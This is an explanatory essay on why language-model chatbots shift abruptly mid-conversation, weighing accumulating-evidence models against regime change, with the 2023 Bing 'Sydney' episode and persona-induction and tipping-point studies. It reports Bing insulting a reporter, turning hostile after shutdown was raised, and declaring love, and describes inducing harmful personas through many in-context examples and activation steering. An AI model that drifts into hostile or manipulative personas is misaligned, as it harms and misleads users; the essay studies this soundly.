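# Explaining sudden shifts in language-model dialogue: growing quantities or a change of regime

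## What shifts in a conversation, and two ways to explain it

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Its manner usually stays much the same throughout a conversation, but sometimes it changes within a few turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). A polite assistant may begin to insult the user or write in the voice of another character. There are two broad ways to explain such a shift, and both can fit the same transcript. One is that some quantity, such as the evidence in the conversation or the pressure from the user, grew smoothly until it passed a threshold. The other is that the conversation entered a new regime, where different variables and rules predict what the model will write.

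### The Bing chatbot, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft previewed a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking to it and described the conversation in a column that The Irish Times reprinted as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023). The conversation started normally. Roose then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide and repress, and pressed Bing to describe its own. The chatbot generated replies about wanting to be free and powerful. After about an hour, it produced a message that gave its name as Sydney and declared love for Roose. For much of the next hour, its replies kept returning to that theme, even when Roose tried to change the subject.

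Microsoft's public explanation centred on the length of conversations. Its post of 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, placed the trouble in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" and suggested two causes. Very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes picks up the tone of the user's messages. Two days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, adding that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60 on 21 February. By April, Microsoft was calling the problem "conversational drift" in *The new Bing* (2023), which again gave the limit on turns as the response.

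Other conversations from the same weeks suggest that the number of turns only marks when the shift happened and doesn't explain it. Bing repeatedly insulted Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler. According to WFAE (2023), a public radio station, the belligerence began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut the bot down. The Associated Press also got defensive replies after just a handful of questions about Bing's past mistakes, well short of fifteen.

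Microsoft's suggestion about tone doesn't necessarily depend on length either, since a long session merely gives the user more room to set a tone. *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces a related hint from Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, that if a user kept writing rude or strange things for several turns, the model could lose track of who had said what and start predicting the user's next line. In that account, the number of turns matters only when they are rude or strange, so twenty polite questions would presumably not have the same effect.

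Microsoft's plans for the cap fit this reading. In *Building the New Bing*, Microsoft executive Jordi Ribas wrote that the company was expanding the caps as it improved the model's tone and "grounding", the use of search results to support answers. If the safe number of turns rises as tone and grounding improve, the number of turns cannot be the whole cause.

The cap also doesn't work as an experiment. Starting a fresh session clears the accumulated text, the provocations, and the model's own odd replies all at once. Microsoft was also changing other things in the same days. Willison describes aggressive filters that cut Bing off when users got it talking about its opinions or feelings, and O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*, noted that Bing now declined questions it would have answered a week earlier. If the strange conversations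 became rarer after the middle of February, the cap may be only part of the reason. Comparing a long, dull conversation with a short, provocative one would have separated the effect of length from that of provocation, but the post announcing the cap reports no such comparison.

### How a chat model turns context into a reply

Separating the possible causes requires knowing roughly how a language model gets from a user's message to a reply. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each reply, it takes in its context, which is all the text available to it at that point, including the conversation so far. Much of this text may be invisible to the user. According to Microsoft, Bing's context includes the user's message, the recent conversation history, the top search results, and a "metaprompt" of standing instructions.

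From the context the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, give the formula as

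p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is a setting called the sampling temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play and that the first scores one point higher than the second. At T = 1 it has a probability of about 73%. At T = 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. As T approaches zero the model always picks the top-scoring token. At very high T it picks almost blindly.

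The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its scores, stay the same throughout the conversation. Anthropic's tutorial for general readers, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, divides everything a model can draw on into what training left in the weights and what is in the current context. Even "memory" across conversations consists of notes that the software inserts into the context. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request to its models "independent and stateless", so an application continues a conversation by resending the earlier messages.

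A language model with the same weights, settings and context assigns the same probability to each possible next token. So when a chatbot's behavior changes mid-conversation, the cause is the text of the conversation, random sampling, or a change the company made that the user can't see.

A chance reply can have lasting effects because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the possible continuations of a dialogue as a branching tree, through which sampling traces a single path. On this view, the model produces a distribution over characters that would fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one character at the start, and the distribution narrows as the dialogue goes on. If sampling produces an improbable message about a secret name, some later messages become much more likely.

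The context can also change without the user seeing it. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, so length alone may make replies worse. The same documentation describes software that summarises the earlier parts of a long conversation, and chat interfaces that drop the oldest material first. Replacing fifty turns with a summary would be enough to explain a sudden change in the replies, so anyone studying a shift should rule out such edits early.

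A system can change regime without any change in its parts, as water does when it boils. Fixed weights therefore don't by themselves favour the growing-quantity explanation.

### Water, and some terms from physics

Heating water at sea level from 20 °C to 90 °C lowers its density smoothly, by about 3%. At 100 °C the water boils, and the steam is about 1,600 times less dense than the liquid. Temperature is the control variable, the quantity that someone varies or that grows by itself. Density is the order parameter, the measured quantity whose value shows which state the system is in. (A language model's sampling temperature is a different quantity, although its formula comes from the physics of heat.) In a conversation, the control variable might be the number of turns or of hostile user messages, and the order parameter might be the share of replies that contain insults.

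A *threshold effect* is any large change in behaviour over a small range of the control variable, whatever its cause. The cause can be mundane. Arnold and colleagues prompted several language models with a single whole number and measured how much the distribution of outputs changed from one number to the next. The distribution changed sharply between 2020 and 2021 in every model they tried from Pythia, a family of openly available models. They think this is probably because the software that splits text into tokens encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two.

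Two narrower terms describe what would happen to a steep change if the system kept growing. A *crossover* would stay smooth, however steep it looks. A *phase transition*, in the strict sense, becomes a mathematical singularity, such as a true jump, in the limit of an infinitely large system. Boiling at ordinary pressure is an example. Writers on language models often use "phase transition" more loosely. Arnold and colleagues say they mean any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter changes, which this report calls a threshold effect.

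They apply the stricter standard in one case. When they raised the sampling temperature of the smallest Pythia model, its output went from sensible to random at around T = 0.5, and they said this might be better described as a crossover. They had seen a similar transition in a basic model that picks words by overall frequency, where words don't influence one another. This is a good reason for caution, because phase transitions in physics arise from interactions among many parts.

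A *regime* is a range of conditions in which one set of variables and rules predicts behaviour. An engineer can treat the volume of liquid water as nearly fixed as it heats, but once the water boils into steam, the engineer needs a law that relates volume to pressure and temperature. Because regimes are defined by what predicts behaviour, a system can also move between them through a smooth crossover, without a phase transition. Showing that a shift in dialogue is not a true phase transition would therefore not refute the claim that the regime changed.

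### Two claims about one curve

Suppose someone runs the same kind of conversation a thousand times and plots the share of hostile replies at each turn. The curve stays near zero for ten turns, climbs steeply over the next four and levels off near the top. Defenders of both explanations can accept this curve but disagree about what produced it.

If a quantity was growing, the same rule applies at every turn. The usual way to make this exact is with log-odds, log(p/(1−p)) for a probability p, because equal pieces of evidence add equal amounts to it. If the log-odds of a hostile reply start at −6 and grow steadily by 1 each turn, the probability rises from about 0.2% to 12% over the first four turns, which a casual observer could easily miss, and from 12% to 88% over the next four.

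If the regime changed, no single rule of that kind covers the whole conversation. Before the shift, the user's question and the search results might be enough to predict a reply. Afterwards, the role established by earlier replies might be a better predictor, and the question might matter little. Writers call this emergence, meaning that a form of organisation has appeared that one can describe and predict without its fine detail.

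Early reactions to Bing included rough versions of both explanations. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the further a user teases a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from grounded reality, which describes steady growth. Roose described "a kind of split personality", with one persona for search and another called Sydney, which is closer to a change of regime.

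The two explanations part company over what else ought to be true:

| What to examine | If a quantity grew | If the regime changed |
|---|---|---|
| The curve on a finer scale, such as log-odds | The jump becomes a steady slope | A break remains |
| A rule fitted to the turns before the shift | It still predicts well afterwards | It fails, and a different rule does better |
| The probability of a hostile reply in many separate runs, halfway through the shift | Mostly middling values | Two clusters with few runs between them (*bimodality*) |
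| Gradual withdrawal of the cause | The behaviour returns along the same path | The behaviour may outlast the conditions that started it (*hysteresis*) |
| Activity inside the model | The same internal patterns grow stronger or weaker | The patterns reorganise |

No single row is decisive, because replies feed back into the context, and a quantity that merely grows can therefore reinforce itself and produce clusters or delays without a change of regime. An episode from Roose's conversation shows how hard it can be to choose between the two explanations. Late in the evening, Roose asked for help buying a rake. According to The Irish Times' reprint, Bing gave sensible advice and a series of links, then resumed its declarations of love.

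That looks like an *attractor*, a set of states that a process moves towards from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. But nearly an hour of romantic text was still part of the conversation. If the context retained enough of it, one question about gardening would have barely reduced the accumulated evidence, and the growing-quantity explanation would predict the same relapse. Deleting the romantic messages before asking about rakes would have been a more informative test.

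### Fast, unforeseen, or in need of a new description

Much of the confusion about sudden shifts comes from failing to separate whether the change was fast, whether anyone foresaw it, and whether it needs a new description.

How quickly a conversation shifts depends on the order parameter one chooses. Roose's conversation changed in a single message if the order parameter is whether the model declares love for the user. But if it is whether the model expresses wishes of its own, the change had been under way since the talk of the shadow self, and the declaration looks more like a further step.

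Whether a change was unforeseen depends on what people knew beforehand. Scott said conversations like Roose's would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yet Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports that a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had posted strikingly similar replies on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. They came from a chatbot named Sydney, which Gupta said "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If the post is authentic, a public warning existed almost three months before Roose's column. Either way, surprise is poor evidence about mechanism, because people can be surprised by a steadily growing quantity they never measured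 and can fully expect a change of regime, such as water boiling.

The two explanations differ only in whether a shift needs a new description, and we can't tell that from how fast or surprising the shift is. Arnold and colleagues asked a Mistral model trained to follow instructions whether a given number was larger than 42, and the distribution of its answers changed abruptly around 42. The change was fast and entirely expected, and the same rule, comparing the number with 42, describes the answers on both sides. A conversation might instead move gradually, over sixty turns, from search help to a shared story. By the end, the plot might predict the replies better than the user's literal questions do, even though the conversation never changed quickly.

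The published Bing transcripts cannot show which explanation is right. Roose's conversation took place only once, and sampling might have led to a different second hour if someone had sent the same messages again. Drawing the curve that the two explanations are about would take many such repetitions.

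## The case for a growing quantity

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) drew such curves in a simpler setting than a two-hour conversation with Bing. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, they filled a model's context with short question-and-answer exchanges that all expressed the same unusual attitude, then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question with that attitude. As the exchanges accumulated, the probability stayed low at first, then climbed steeply and levelled off. A rule in which each exchange adds some evidence reproduced the curve. In that setting at least, steady growth in one quantity was enough to produce a sudden change.

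One of their datasets has a thousand yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. The sample answers are those of someone who believes that life has no meaning. Half are Yes and half are No, so a model can't imitate this persona just by agreeing. Without examples, the model assigns these answers a fairly low probability because the later stages of its training discourage them. After enough examples, it gives them most of the time. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its context.

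### From Bayes' rule to the curve

The derivation treats the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about the text. Under c, the assistant in this conversation believes that life has no meaning. Under c′, it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds between them after a set of examples x:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

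The first ratio on the right is the odds before any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the examples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds of c equal a starting value, b, plus the examples' contribution.

To calculate that contribution, Bigelow and colleagues borrow a rule from research on how people learn concepts, under which a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer that contradicts it. All N examples fit c and contradict c′, so only c′ loses log-likelihood, and the evidence for c grows in proportion to N.

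Real models give later examples less weight. Earlier experiments with long lists of examples had found that the benefit of each further example shrinks roughly as a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues added a discount. If the nth example contributes A/n^α, the first N contribute about γN^(1−α) in total, where γ = A/(1−α). Every example counts equally when α = 0, while doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples when α = 0.5. The discount is based on observation, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner with this likelihood rule would have an α of zero.

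The last term comes from an intervention that has no counterpart in ordinary conversation. As a model processes text, its successive layers hold intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for answers that fit the persona, subtract the average for answers that don't, and treat the difference as a direction. In activation steering they add m times that direction to the activations while the model runs. If the log-odds of the persona depend linearly on how far the activations lie in that direction, steering adds a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the text says. Putting the terms together gives the paper's equation 9:

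log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of a persona-matching answer is then 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)).

The steering term is useful as a check, even though nobody steers a chatbot's activations in this way during an ordinary chat, because examples and steering affect the model by different routes. If their effects add up on the log-odds scale, that is some reason to think that a single quantity lies behind the behaviour and that the scale isn't just a convenient way to plot it.

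The old and new behaviours are equally likely when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose there is no steering (m = 0), the log-odds start at b = −6, and each example adds γ = 0.5 with no discount (α = 0). Then N* is 12.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 6 | −3 | 0.05 |
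| 10 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.95 |

Each example adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The first raises the probability by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the thirteenth raises it by 12 points, more than seventy times as much.

Changing one number at a time shows what each term does. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the crossover from 12 examples to 8, and subtracting 2 moves it to 16. With α = 0.5 and no steering, the crossover moves to 144. A lower b also delays the change and makes it look sharper relative to the length of the run.

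### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, and repeated them on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are of similar size. They used five personas. Two came from a group about moral nihilism, including the one about the meaning of life, and the other three had harmful traits. For each persona they tried 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, at 29 steering strengths, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples at each setting. That produced 725 averages for each persona and model, to which they fitted just four numbers: a, b, γ and α. (A single sequence may behave less smoothly than the average of a hundred.)

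They tested the equation on held-out data. In each round they set aside three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the four numbers to the rest, and predicted the results at those three. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The correlation between predicted and measured crossover points was 0.97.

These fits are very good for so few parameters. However, the held-back results were for certain steering strengths, not certain context lengths, so the equation had already been fitted to the whole curve, from no examples to 128, at other strengths. A more relevant test for conversations would be to fit the equation only to results from before the change and see whether it predicts when the change will come. Many of the 725 averages also lie on long plateaus near a probability of 1, where almost any S-shaped curve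 would fit well. The crossover points are better evidence than the overall correlation because they depend on the steep part of the curve.

The equation also worked beyond the original setting. The crossover correlations were 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples, the overall correlation was again 0.98. Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task without a persona. They showed the model sentences from financial news with systematically swapped labels, so a sentence about rising profits might be labelled "Negative". The model needed many more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to adopt a persona, but the equation still predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits the model tends to express anyway, such as an interest in science.

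Steering mostly behaved as the equation predicts. Positive strengths shifted the curve towards fewer examples, and negative strengths shifted it towards more. But very strong steering pushed the probability towards 0.5 even after many examples. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Simple addition therefore holds only within a limited range, at least for this way of constructing the steering direction.

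Bigelow and colleagues call the regions on either side of N* "phases". But equation 9 applies unchanged on both sides and has no singularity at N*. In the terms used for water, they have found a steep threshold effect that follows a single rule throughout.

### From fixed examples to open conversation

The persona examples are a little like a chat because each one pairs a user's message with an assistant's reply, so N counts turns. But the researchers supplied all the earlier replies, whereas in a real conversation the model's own sampled replies become part of the context and the user reacts to them. The examples also came in random order, had one-word answers, and all fit the same persona.

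Conversations usually contain mixed evidence. The likelihood rule can handle this in principle, because an answer that contradicts c counts against c as much as a matching answer counts against c′. Before any discount, fifteen examples in favour and five against would count the same as ten in favour. Enough contrary text should also bring the old behaviour back. Bigelow and colleagues did not test such mixtures. The rule also does not specify how many units of evidence an insult, a joke or a search query is worth.

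Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used a setting closer to conversation, in which models received evidence one turn at a time. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin and, after each flip, estimated the probability that the next would be heads. For someone who starts with no idea of the bias, the correct estimate is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so after 75 heads in 100 flips it is about 0.75.

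The models generally moved in the right direction as the flips accumulated, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. This is at most a minor problem for the growing-quantity explanation, which requires the additions to be steady but not necessarily correct. The fitted value of γ in Equation 9 allows for models that move too little or too much.

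A bigger problem is that the size of the updates depends on how the evidence arrives. The smaller models could give visibly different estimates when the same flips came in a single prompt instead of turn by turn, although this gap shrank in larger models. Samanta and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models either read the story in instalments or received it from a simulated user in conversation. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the user was at fault, especially early on, though the larger models corrected much of this bias as the evidence came in. In a similar comparison with medical symptoms, five of the seven models gave less probability to the correct level of urgency when they were conversing with the patient.

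The facts of each case were the same, so conversation evidently changes how much they count. A value of γ measured on lists of examples therefore can't be assumed to apply to a chat. The general form of the equation might still hold with different numbers, but these results don't establish that.

### When one score overtakes another

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They start from attention, which a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens before choosing the next one. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) reduces the model to a single attention unit, or "head", that chooses between desirable and undesirable outputs.

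Each piece of text in this simplified model is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. P is the prompt, G is a desirable output and D is an undesirable one. The dot product of two vectors is larger when the arrows are longer or point in more similar directions. To choose its next output, the head gives each earlier piece of text a weight that grows exponentially with the dot product of that piece and the latest one. It then adds up the weighted vectors to form a summary of the context, and chooses the option whose vector has the larger dot product with this summary.

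Suppose that the prompt favours G and the head has already produced n desirable outputs. Apart from a positive factor that affects its size but not its sign, G's lead over D is

lead = e^(P·G) × P·(G − D) − n × e^(G·G) × G·(D − G)

The first term is the advantage that the prompt gives to G, and it stays fixed. In the second, every further desirable output takes away the same amount, provided that G·D is larger than G·G. That condition means that the desirable vector has a larger dot product with the undesirable one than with itself, which can happen if D is a longer arrow pointing in roughly the same direction. If it fails, the lead never disappears and the output doesn't tip. If it holds, the lead reaches zero at

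n* = [e^(P·G) × P·(G − D)] / [e^(G·G) × G·(D − G)]

Suppose the prompt gives G a lead of 1.0 over D, and each desirable output reduces that lead by 0.3. After one, two, three and four outputs, the lead is 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. A program that always picks the top-scoring option would write G four times and then switch to D. The lead falls by the same 0.3 each time, but the visible output changes completely between the fourth output and the fifth.

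The sampling formula is closely related to equation 9. With only two options, their log-odds equal the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature. If that difference passes smoothly through zero, the probability of choosing one option follows a smooth S-shaped curve at ordinary temperatures, and the curve approaches a step as the temperature approaches zero.

Johnson and Huo also use the formula to argue that adding "please" and "thank you" to a prompt has a negligible effect on n*, because the vectors for such words should lie almost at right angles to those for substantive outputs. They do not test this assumption about the vectors in a working chatbot. Their only numerical check in that paper was a simulation of the same simplified head. It tipped after ten desirable outputs, as predicted, which confirms the algebra but is little evidence about real models.

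Johnson and Huo tested the formula on real models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026). G and D stand for groups of sentences with similar meanings, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". Each vector is averaged over six phrases and taken from a late stage of the model's computation. They asked six small models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For each of the 18 model-question pairs, they predicted whether undesirable output would begin immediately or after a delay.

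The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13, only three fewer. As a rough guide, a method with a 13-in-18 chance of being right each time would score 16 or better about 9% of the time by luck. The cases also aren't independent, since the same three questions recur across related models.

A bigger limitation for sudden shifts in dialogue is that only five of the 18 cases had a delay. An answer that is undesirable from the start has not shifted. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and they were tested on single questions and always chose the most probable token. The method can also misclassify negated sentences. A separate check of whole sentences gave a different result from the vectors in two cases, both involving phrases like "The Earth is not flat", which uses nearly the same words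 as the false claim.

Later versions address some of these limits. Adding Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, brought the score to 19 out of 21. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026), the same group extended the derivation from one head to many layers. Under its simplifying assumptions, each extra layer restores some of the prompt's influence and so delays the tipping, but the output still flips where the gap between the two scores crosses zero. Huo and Johnson acknowledge the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head model and caution that the 21 cases are unbalanced and partly dependent on one another. The argument that a smooth overtaking can flip the output doesn't depend on those cases, but it is much less certain whether this formula can predict when a real conversation will shift.

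Both models explain the shift by a growing quantity, but they differ in which quantity grows. In equation 9, examples of the new behaviour are evidence for it, and ordinary replies should help maintain the old behaviour. In the delayed case of the tipping formula, desirable outputs gradually reduce their own lead. A long conversation with only ordinary replies should therefore be safe under the first model but could eventually tip under the second.

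### What grows in longer interactions

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from a Stanford collection of real conversations with 19 people who had reported psychological harm. They used the Stanford researchers' codes for each message to study what predicted an undesirable reply. Their method was logistic regression, which adds up the effects of several factors on the log-odds scale.

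The share of earlier content that was undesirable was the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 4.7 for a one-unit increase (about 1.55 in log-odds). An undesirable user message in the previous turn had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had an odds ratio of 1.04, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. This fits the evidence from Bing, where the number of turns seemed to matter less than their content. It also doesn't support the idea that ordinary replies cause a sudden shift just by accumulating.

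However, the result doesn't quite match equation 9, because a share doesn't accumulate as a count does. If a third of the content is undesirable, the share is the same at turn 30 and at turn 300, whereas a running total of evidence would normally have changed a great deal. Logistic regression also can't show that effects add up in log-odds, because it assumes they do.

Johnson and Huo argue that the pattern rules out a simpler explanation, that conversations tend to stay on the same topic, because the two leading predictors would then have had similar odds ratios. But the size of an odds ratio depends on the predictor's units, so comparing the odds ratio for a share with the one for the presence of a single message doesn't rule out this explanation. A user who returns to the same troubling subject could cause both the earlier content and the later replies.

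Experiments that vary the amount of context can give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked models for their positions, had them debate or read at length, and then asked again. They also measured behaviour by recording which action a model chose in tasks where the choice implied a position. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%.

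Geng and colleagues tested how the effect depended on the number of rounds by having one model try to persuade the other over two to ten rounds. Stated beliefs moved in the early rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Equation 9 can fit this pattern if the two measures have different starting log-odds or gain different amounts from each round. Stated beliefs and behaviour could then cross over at different points in the same conversation, so the estimated time of a shift would depend on which was measured.

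The pattern was less regular when models read political texts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. With conservative texts, more reading generally meant more change. With progressive texts, any change usually came early. The models mostly leaned progressive already, so they had less room to move in that direction. A probability close to 1 hardly changes however much evidence is added, so the underlying log-odds may still have been growing after the early plateau.

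These dose-response results probably overstate how regular the effect is in general, because Geng and colleagues chose the two persuasion techniques that had produced the strongest shifts for the experiments on length, and reading topics that had already produced observable shifts. Even so, the shifts increased with the amount of context, as expected if a growing quantity causes them, and this happened in much more capable models than those in the persona and tipping experiments.

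What the models were accumulating is less clear. The researchers masked the sentences in the political texts that were most relevant to each survey question, but this didn't consistently reduce the shift. After conservative texts, the rate for Grok 4 was 86.7% with ten sentences masked and 90% with two hundred masked. The growing quantity may therefore depend more on a text's general slant than on its arguments about the survey question. However, the method finds sentences by similarity of meaning, so it could miss passages that matter for other reasons.

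### Two things the equation takes as given

Equation 9 describes a contest between two options, but it doesn't explain why those are the options. In the persona experiments, the researchers chose c, defined c′ as everything else, and supplied examples to match. In the tipping experiments, they wrote the phrases that defined the two groups. Nobody chose the options in Kevin Roose's conversation. Once Sydney is one of the options, a growing quantity can explain why it overtook the search assistant when it did, but not why the alternative was a lovelorn character called Sydney rather than one of the many others the model could have written.

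Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models learn concepts in training and that the context then raises or lowers the probability of each one. This is plausible, but it leaves open how training creates these concepts and how the model stores them. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) say in *The Shape of Beliefs* that the field still lacks a mechanistic account of how models encode beliefs and update them with new evidence.

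The researchers also take the starting point, b, as given. They estimate it from the behaviour they want to explain and have no way to calculate it from a model's training. Yet b has a large effect on the timing. In the worked example, changing it from −6 to −4 moves the crossover from 12 examples to 8. In a deployed chatbot, b would also have to include the effect of everything in the context before the first turn, including any standing instructions from the company. A change to Bing's metaprompt could therefore have moved the crossover by several turns without any change in what users wrote, and measuring the shift would have required new conversations.

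## The case for a change of regime

Equation 9 does not explain where its two options come from, which defenders of the regime explanation think is the interesting part. An argument from physics shows how a new description of a conversation could become necessary even though the model's weights never change.

### More is different

Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, argued in a 1972 article called "More Is Different" that each level of size and complexity needs its own concepts. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out from them how large and complicated things behave. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which electricity flows without resistance, thirty years before anyone explained it.

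His simplest example was a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics apply equally to the pyramid and its inverted form, and the nitrogen passes through to the other side about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, never turns into its mirror image at normal temperatures. The same laws govern all four molecules, but a chemist has to allow for both forms of ammonia and can treat the handedness of sugar as fixed.

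A language model's weights correspond to the physical laws. They allow many characters, but a conversation may settle into one for so long that the others no longer help predict it. This is only an analogy, and Anderson acknowledged that simple matter might offer no useful parallel to complex biological and cultural systems.

The article ends with an apocryphal joke, which Condensed Concepts' *Money and more is different* (2020) reproduces. F. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us, and Ernest Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. The dispute about chatbots is similar, since it concerns whether sudden shifts in their dialogue come from a larger quantity, as in Hemingway's explanation, or a different regime, as in Fitzgerald's.

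Anderson credited Marx with the idea that differences in quantity become differences in quality, but the idea is older. In *Science of Logic*, Hegel observed that a thing's quantity can vary without affecting its quality, but that a change in quantity eventually destroys it. According to Hibben's *Hegel's Logic* (1902), Hegel illustrated the point with the temperature of water. In *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels made the transformation of quantity into quality one of three general laws of nature, society and thought. The law is too vague to help explain a chatbot's behavior because it doesn't specify which quantity matters or when the change will come. It fits a persona that takes over after twelve examples as well as it fits boiling water, so it can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

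### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make the argument more exactly in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They hold that emergence requires a system to reorganise in a way that supports a new and often shorter description, which still predicts what the system will do. The description "screens off" the fine detail, so knowing that detail as well adds little. For instance, fluid dynamics predicts how a fluid will flow from a few bulk properties, such as total mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every particle as molecular dynamics does.

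This definition does not involve speed. Krakauer and colleagues write that there is "no requirement for discontinuity" in the phenomena themselves. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone speaks of emergence: growth in the number of parts, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding information, the use of abilities from one task on another, and rapid change. But even a rapid change counts only if it produces an organisation that lends itself to a new description.

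Research on language models mostly uses the word "emergent" differently. In an influential 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition as one example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Other researchers dispute whether such jumps remain when the scoring method changes.

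Krakauer and colleagues would not count even a genuine jump in performance as enough to show emergence. They point out that a computer program may work only once it is complete, so adding the last loop can make its performance jump without that jump being an emergent property. Fluid dynamics involves no such jump, but it is a standard case of emergence in their sense.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent because they come from cooperation among many simple units, and nobody can in practice derive them from what each unit does. That may well be right, but it proves little about a sudden shift, because a model's ordinary replies are just as hard to derive from its units. The case for a change of regime depends on whether some shorter description predicts the replies, and the difficulty of deriving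 them from the units doesn't settle that.

Speed and new rules are therefore separate matters, and a change can combine them in four ways:

| | The same rules apply throughout | New rules apply afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | A model's answers to whether a number is larger than 42 flip at 42 | Water boils at 100 °C |
| **Gradual** | Liquid water loses about 3% of its density between 20 °C and 90 °C | As a gas gains molecules, a few bulk properties come to predict its flow |

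The persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues belong in the top left cell (a jump without a change of regime), because equation 9 applies on both sides of the steep stretch. A sixty-turn drift from search help into a shared story might belong in the bottom right (a smooth shift with a change of regime). So the abruptness of a shift is not enough to establish whether the regime changed.

### What a regime of dialogue would be

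In a regime of dialogue, a few variables, such as a role-play character's name, mood and aims, would predict the next reply so well that the rest of the transcript would add little.

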